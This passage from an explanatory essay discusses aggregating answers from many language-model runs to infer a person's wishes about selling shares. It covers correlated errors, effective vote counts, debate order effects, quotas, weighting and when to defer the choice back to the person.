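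Their advice on presenting a single answer covers only questions with a correct answer, so it excludes the fairness of a policy, which they count as normative. A system that handles millions of queries can hide legitimate disagreement from its users if it treats a contested question as settled. A split among Anna's runs may likewise mean that she could end up on either side, and she or the fund can consider that possibility only if they see the full tally, with reasons from both sides.

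### Reporting a majority

An operator who wants to pass on the result of a vote, with its assumptions, could report it as follows.

1. State the exact wording of the question and its options, and what would make an answer correct. For Anna, this might be the conclusion she would reach after three months of study.
2. Name the model and describe the prompt, the number of runs and anything that varied between them, such as the order of the arguments.
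3. Give the whole tally and the main reasons on each side. For example, 82 of 101 runs answered "sell".
4. Give the probability of each answer before the vote and explain where it came from. If it came from how most people answer, say whether the model could have used the same information.
5. Give the probability after the vote under more than one assumption about the runs. From even odds, a vote of 82 to 19 gives more than 0.999 if the runs are independent with p = 0.62, and 0.70 in class (a). If tests on volunteers exist, use those. If majorities of about this size were right on 35 of 50 test questions, the estimate is 70 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 56 to 81 percent. If there are no such tests, say that the choice between the assumptions is a guess.
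6. Compare the tally with the splits the model usually produces. Gunn and colleagues recommend an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. If similar questions usually split about 80 to 20 and this one came out 101 to 0, look for a fault in the prompt or the software, and ask again with the options reversed, before reporting any probability.

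## Choosing the runs and the voting rule

Before the first run, the operator has to decide how many runs to do, what should differ between them, whether each run has access to the others' drafts, and how to count their answers. A vote can correct a mistake only if most of the runs avoid it, so the number of runs matters less than the other decisions.

### What to vary between runs

The operator can weaken some of the common causes behind shared errors by making them differ from run to run.

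| What differs between runs | Common cause it weakens | What the runs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | None; it averages out the luck of a single run | Weights, training data, prompt and evidence |
| Wording and order of the options | A lean towards "no" or towards the option in a certain position | The model's picture of Anna |
| Order of the arguments | The head start of whichever argument comes first | The selection of arguments |
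| Starting evidence | Gaps or slant in one description of Anna | Anything Anna hides from every interviewer |
| Model, same developer | The quirks of one set of weights | The developer's data and training aims |
| Developer | One company's training choices | The public writing that all the companies use |

Varying the wording can expose a bias even when it cannot remove it. The earlier model answers "no" 60 percent of the time whatever the operator asks about Anna. If half of the runs are asked "Would she want to sell?" and the other half "Would she want to keep the shares?", the two leanings cancel and the combined vote will be close to a tie, which correctly shows that the answers contain no information about Anna.

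The operator should keep a separate tally for each version of the prompt, because a combined total can hide a large difference between them. With 48 runs on each of two wordings, chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than about 20 percentage points in the share for "sell". A larger gap means the wording is affecting the answer. If runs that were nearly unanimous start to split when the operator shuffles the arguments, the earlier agreement came partly from the order of the arguments.

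Rewording does less to reduce errors that different models share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models together had 2.18 effective votes with the original prompt, 2.17 with new wording, 2.15 with the labels in reverse order and 2.17 with more random sampling. Every model received the same change each time, so these tests rule out one unlucky prompt as the source of the shared errors but do not show what happens when runs of one model receive different prompts. Ding's experiment with shuffled options suggests that varying the prompt between runs can change a model's majority answer quite often.

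New evidence is more valuable than new wording, but the operator has to decide how to distribute it among the runs. Suppose there are five interviews with Anna, and each independently points to the right answer with probability 0.7. A run that reads all five and follows the majority is right 84 percent of the time. Five runs that each read a different interview and then vote do equally well. If 101 runs all read the same interview, their vote is right only 70 percent of the time, even if every run reads it perfectly.

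The simplest option is therefore to give every run all five interviews, unless the extra length causes the model to make more mistakes. The operator can add a few batches that each leave out one interview. If leaving one out reverses the majority, the result depends on that interview, and someone should ask Anna whether she meant what she said in it.

### When a less accurate model is worth adding

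Using models from several developers weakens more common causes than any change of prompt, but the additional models may be less accurate than the best one. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, work out when two less competent voters still improve a majority. They assume that votes are independent and that every voter is right more than half the time. Adding voters i and j to a group with an odd number of members helps if

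[p_i / (1 − p_i)] × [p_j / (1 − p_j)] > p_1 / (1 − p_1),

where p_1 is the competence of the best existing member. As in Condorcet's theorem, the newcomers matter only when the existing vote stands at a margin of one.

Three independent voters who are each right 70 percent of the time reach a correct majority 78.4 percent of the time. Adding two voters who are right 60 and 65 percent of the time raises this to 79.6 percent, although it lowers the group's average competence. The pair helps because the product of their odds of being right, 2.79, exceeds the odds for each original voter, 2.33. Two voters who are each right 60 percent of the time have a product of only 2.25, so adding them instead lowers the group's accuracy to 78.1 percent.

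Correlated errors can reverse such comparisons. Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models is the best choice when errors are independent, and attribute its failures in practice to correlation. In their example, a medical question about how nerve cells move material along their fibers, a mixed panel averaging 72 percent accuracy answered correctly, while a panel of mostly GPT models averaging 81 percent answered incorrectly. They chose that question to make the point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

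Their more systematic evidence comes from a method that builds a panel one model at a time, always adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. On medical exams, general knowledge questions and film reviews, these panels beat panels of the same size made up of the most accurate models. But the method needs an answer key to estimate how informative each model is.

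More voters can also make a panel worse. In the study of nine judges, removing any one of six of them raised the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Choosing only the best judge from each of the seven model families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

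### How many runs, and of how many models

The formula for the effective number of votes assumes that every pair of votes has the same correlation. For a panel of K models with m runs each, it is more realistic to use one correlation, ρ_w, for two runs of the same model and another, ρ_b, for runs of different models. Each run then has m − 1 companions from its own model and (K − 1)m from the others. Adding up the covariances as before gives

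n_eff = Km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ_w + (K − 1)mρ_b).

The table uses ρ_w = 0.6 and ρ_b = 0.3.

| Models | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 2.97 |
| No limit | 1 | No limit | 3.33 |

Ten runs from ten models give almost as many effective votes as 60 runs from five models, and both give far more than 60 runs from one. No number of models can give more than 1/ρ_b effective votes, which is 3.33 here, so an operator who wants more has to find models whose errors are less correlated.

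The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate, that each contributes the same number of runs, and that each of the two correlations is the same for every pair it covers. Real panels are less regular, and the correlations between the nine judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The values of 0.6 and 0.3 are roughly in line with measurements from exams and judging tasks, but they may not hold for value extrapolation.

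Running each model more than once is still useful because it shows how the model's answers split. About 20 runs are enough to distinguish a split near 80 to 20 from one near 50 to 50. If a model gives its most common answer only 55 percent of the time, identifying that answer with 95 percent reliability takes about 270 runs. The extra runs are rarely worthwhile, since a 55 to 45 split is a poor basis for action anyway. A sensible plan is to run a small batch of each model and add more runs only if the result could change what the operator does.

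### Whether the runs should debate first

Runs could also discuss Anna's case before they vote. Discussion gives their votes another common cause, so it is worthwhile only if it also raises the runs' competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who deliberate influence one another, but that their votes do not influence one another if the ballot is secret. An operator can reproduce the secret ballot by letting the runs talk and then collecting all the final votes at the same time.

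The format of the discussion has a large effect. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Each model picked one of five verdicts, such as that the poster was at fault or that nobody was, and the debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. In parallel debates, the models answered at the same time and then read one another's reasons before the next round. In sequential debates, each model saw the answers of the models before it.

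In parallel debates between two models, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in 3.1 percent of debates with Claude and 0.6 percent with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent. In sequential debates, however, GPT-4.1 was the model most influenced by the others. Each verdict it had just read multiplied its odds of choosing the same one by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude hardly reacted.

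Speaking order also changed how often the models agreed. When Claude and GPT-4.1 answered in parallel, they agreed in the first round on 66 percent of the dilemmas. They agreed nearly 90 percent of the time when GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, but only 40 percent when Claude answered after GPT-4.1. An operator who saw only the debates in which Claude spoke first could easily mistake GPT-4.1's conformity for independent support.

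When all three models debated in sequence, almost every debate ended in agreement, but the agreed verdict depended on the order. GPT-4.1 steered more than 70 percent of the dilemmas towards clearing the author when it went first and Claude third. This effect disappeared when Claude went second. If the runs on Anna's question answer in turn, the early ones act much like the opinion leader in Boland's model, and unanimity at the end may add little evidence beyond their answers.

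The study cannot show whether debate made the verdicts better, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers. The researchers ran each debate once, and all three models are now old and did not reason at length before answering. When told to value consensus as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often, so prompting for agreement may just make the answers less stable.

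An operator can test debate on questions that volunteers have already answered after reflection. The operator records each run's private vote before the debate and its vote afterwards, then counts how many wrong votes became right and how many right votes became wrong. If debate corrects 12 votes in every 100 and turns 9 others from right to wrong, the net gain is only three correct votes per 100, even if agreement rose from 60 to 90 percent.

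Theory gives some reason to be cautious with small panels. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, model jurors who learn over time while a growing consensus makes their votes more correlated. With their standard settings, juries of three or five eventually do worse than a single juror who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can do better. This result depends partly on their assumption that consensus lowers individual competence. They also cap the correlation at 1/(n − 1), or 0.17 for a jury of seven, which is below most of the correlations measured among models. The figure of seven is therefore not a guide to how many runs should take part in a debate.

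### Majorities and quotas

A simple majority is the natural starting point because it needs no estimate of anyone's competence. With several models, the operator can count every run or count each model's modal answer as one vote. Suppose three models have a p_q of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 on Anna's question. In a large batch with equal numbers of runs per model, 43 percent of the runs are right, so counting runs gives the wrong answer and counting models gives the right one. If the values are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45 instead, 62 percent of the runs are right but two of the three models favor the wrong answer, so counting runs is the method that gives the right answer. Counting models limits the damage from one confident and mistaken model, but it gives a model whose runs split 55 to 45 as much influence as one whose runs split 95 to 5.

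A stricter rule adopts an answer only if at least k of the n runs give it. Correlation usually changes the chance that the correct answer meets this quota. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, prove that there is one quota at which correlation makes no difference. Below this *correlation-robust quota*, more correlation reduces the chance that the correct answer is adopted, and above it more correlation increases that chance.

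Kaniovski (2010), in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications*, gives the formula. When there is no correlation beyond pairs, the effect of correlation is proportional to

(k − 1)/(n − 1) − p,

which is zero when k = 1 + (n − 1)p. The intuition is that correlation spreads out the number of right votes. If the quota is well above the average number of right votes, a wider spread makes it easier to reach. If the quota is well below the average, a wider spread makes it easier to miss.

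For nine voters with p = 0.75, the robust quota is seven. The correct answer receives at least seven votes 60 percent of the time, whatever the correlation. Under simple majority rule, it wins 95 percent of the time if the votes are independent and 80 percent of the time if their correlation is 0.2. The quota makes the chance of success predictable but lower, so Kaniovski recommends it only when limiting the effect of correlation matters more than accuracy.

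The quota looks better if the operator can leave the question undecided. With a correlation of 0.2, the wrong answer reaches seven votes in 1.5 percent of cases and neither answer does in 38 percent, so about 97.5 percent of the answers that meet the quota are correct.

Like Kaniovski's formula for simple majorities, the formula behind this rule cannot describe large batches of strongly correlated runs of one model. The quota also depends on p, which the operator may not know. *A note on the probability of at least k successes* extends the analysis to voters of unequal competence and confirms that correlation can help or hurt depending on the quota, but it also assumes the same correlation for every pair of voters.

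A high quota improves accuracy only if the model's runs agree less when the model is wrong. Among the earlier examples, this is true of class (b), where p_q is 0.9 or 0.4, but not of class (a), where p_q is 0.8 or 0.2.

### Weights and abstention

If some voters are more reliable than others, a majority wastes information by counting them equally. For independent votes on two equally likely answers, the best rule gives a voter of competence p the weight

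w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and adopts the answer with the larger total. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan credit this result to papers by Nitzan and Paroush in 1982 and by Shapley and Grofman in 1984. The weights are the logarithms of the odds in Bayes' theorem, so adding them is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. A voter with p = 0.5 has a weight of zero, and a voter with p below 0.5 has a negative weight and counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

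Suppose a model with competence 0.8 answers "sell" and two models with competence 0.7 answer "keep". The weights are 1.39 for "sell" and 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.69 for "keep", so "keep" wins. But if the two weaker models always give the same answer, their agreement adds no evidence, so they should count once. Then "sell" wins by 1.39 to 0.85 and is right with probability 0.63.

Shapley and Grofman also considered votes that depend on one another. The general rule is to compare how probable the whole pattern of votes would be if each answer were correct. This requires knowing how often every pattern occurs, and ten models can produce 1,024 patterns of right and wrong votes. In practice one has to simplify, for example by using only the correlations between pairs of models.

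Weighting the votes of language models has had modest results. In the study of nine judges, a plain majority was right on 72.0 percent of items in the main test, and weighting the models by their accuracy on other items raised this to 72.2 percent. Weights that also allowed for correlations between pairs of models helped on one of the other tests but did worse than a plain majority on another. On three of the four tests, the best single model beat the plain majority by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

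For value questions, the main problem is that we seldom have known correct answers from which to estimate p. Even a direct test on volunteers gives an imprecise estimate. If a model predicts correctly for 60 out of 100 volunteers, its true accuracy could easily be between 50 and 70 percent, so its weight could be between 0 and 0.85.

Some methods estimate each voter's competence without an answer key, from how often that voter agrees with the others. They are risky when voters share errors, because a model that makes the common mistakes will look reliable. One such method, Dawid–Skene, scored 70.7 percent on the main test for the nine judges, below the plain majority, although it did slightly better than the majority on one of the other tests.

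Another option is to let unreliable voters abstain. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge 2026), each voter first answers a series of practice questions and learns after each one whether it was right. It uses its record to estimate the probability that its competence is above 1/2, and it votes on the final question only if that probability exceeds a threshold. For example, a voter that starts with no information and gets three practice questions right and two wrong is about 65 percent sure that its competence is above 1/2. It would vote if the threshold were 50 percent and abstain if it were 75 percent. Karge proves that Condorcet's limit still holds for the voters who remain, assuming their judgments are independent.

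The practice questions have the same problem as weights, because somebody has to know the answers. They also measure general competence rather than competence on Anna's question, so a model that is right 80 percent of the time would vote confidently on a question that misleads it. Neither weights nor abstention can improve a vote among runs of one model on the same prompt, because those runs all have the same competence. They would all get the same weight, and would all vote or all abstain.

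### What to do with the result

Once the votes are in, the operator can act on the answer, keep both options open, or return the question to Anna. Suppose that acting on the right answer is worth G more than doing nothing, and acting on the wrong one costs L. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability that the answer is right exceeds

L / (G + L).

If wrongly selling the shares would be four times as bad as rightly selling them would be good, the threshold is 0.8. In class (a), a majority is never more than 70 percent likely to be right, so no number of runs would justify the sale. A more reversible action has a lower L and therefore a lower threshold. For instance, the fund could stop buying new arms shares for Anna but keep those she has. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to keep good options open when an extrapolation does not settle a question.

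Many operators will not know the probability well enough to use this formula and will rely on agreement instead. They can treat strong agreement as enough reason to act, or they can treat disagreement as a reason to stop and require some further reason to act even when the runs agree. The table shows what happens if the operator counts nine or more identical answers out of 11 as strong agreement.

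| 1,000 questions, 11 runs on each | Strong agreement, right | Strong agreement, wrong | No strong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, p = 0.62 | 148 | 4 | 848 |
| Class (a) | 432 | 185 | 383 |
| Class (b) | 413 | 65 | 522 |

For independent runs, acting on strong agreement is very safe. But in class (a), it leads to 185 wrong actions out of 617, an error rate of 30 percent, which is no better than acting on every large majority. Using disagreement only as a reason to stop doesn't detect those 185 errors either, but it means the operator needs another reason to act on any of the 617 answers, which might prevent some of the errors.

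For example, the fund could show Anna the answer with the main reasons on each side and ask whether she accepts it. Suppose she would reject 60 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones. The fund would then act on 411 right answers and 74 wrong ones, and its error rate would fall to 15 percent. The improvement comes entirely from Anna's information about herself, which the runs lack. It would be smaller if the model's account of the reasons persuaded her to accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

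An operator who stops on disagreement also gives up correct answers. In class (a), the majority is right in 263 of the 383 cases without strong agreement. The nine judges, which are different models, show a similar trade-off. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of these. They disagreed on the other 681, where the majority was wrong on 251 and right on 430. Disagreement therefore flagged about 90 percent of the panel's errors, but most of the items it flagged had a correct majority. Disagreement among runs of one model would probably flag a smaller share of errors, because the runs tend to agree even when they are wrong.

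Stopping also favours the default option, if there is one. If the fund keeps the arms shares whenever the vote is unclear, every stop has the same effect as an answer of "keep". Most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested leaned towards "no", so the stopping rule and the models' bias could push the fund in the same direction. The operator should choose the default on its merits, and ask Anna soon if delay would decide the matter.

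A split can also help the operator decide what to do next. If adding an interview makes the runs agree, the first prompt probably lacked an important fact. If the split depends on the prompt's wording, the operator should fix the prompt before drawing any conclusion about Anna. If the split persists across models and wordings, even with full evidence, she may be able to end up on either side, and the choice should go back to her.

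### Checklist

1. Choose the default action, the number of runs and the voting rule before seeing any answers.
2. Ask the question in opposite wordings, shuffle the options and arguments, and keep a separate tally for each version.
3. Give every run all the evidence, and run extra batches that each leave out one piece of it.
4. Spend the budget on models with different errors before adding runs of the same model. If there are test questions with known answers, use them to check both accuracy and shared errors.
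5. Start with about 20 runs of each model, and add more only if they could change the decision.
6. If the runs debate, record their votes beforehand and collect the final votes in parallel. Keep the debate only if it corrects more votes than it spoils.
7. Use a simple majority unless tests on similar questions support a quota, weights or abstention.
8. Work out how likely the answer must be to justify acting, given the cost of a mistake, and check whether majorities of this size have been right that often.
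9. If the runs disagree, find out whether the wording, the evidence or Anna's own uncertainty explains it. If they agree, look for a reason to act that does not come from the runs.
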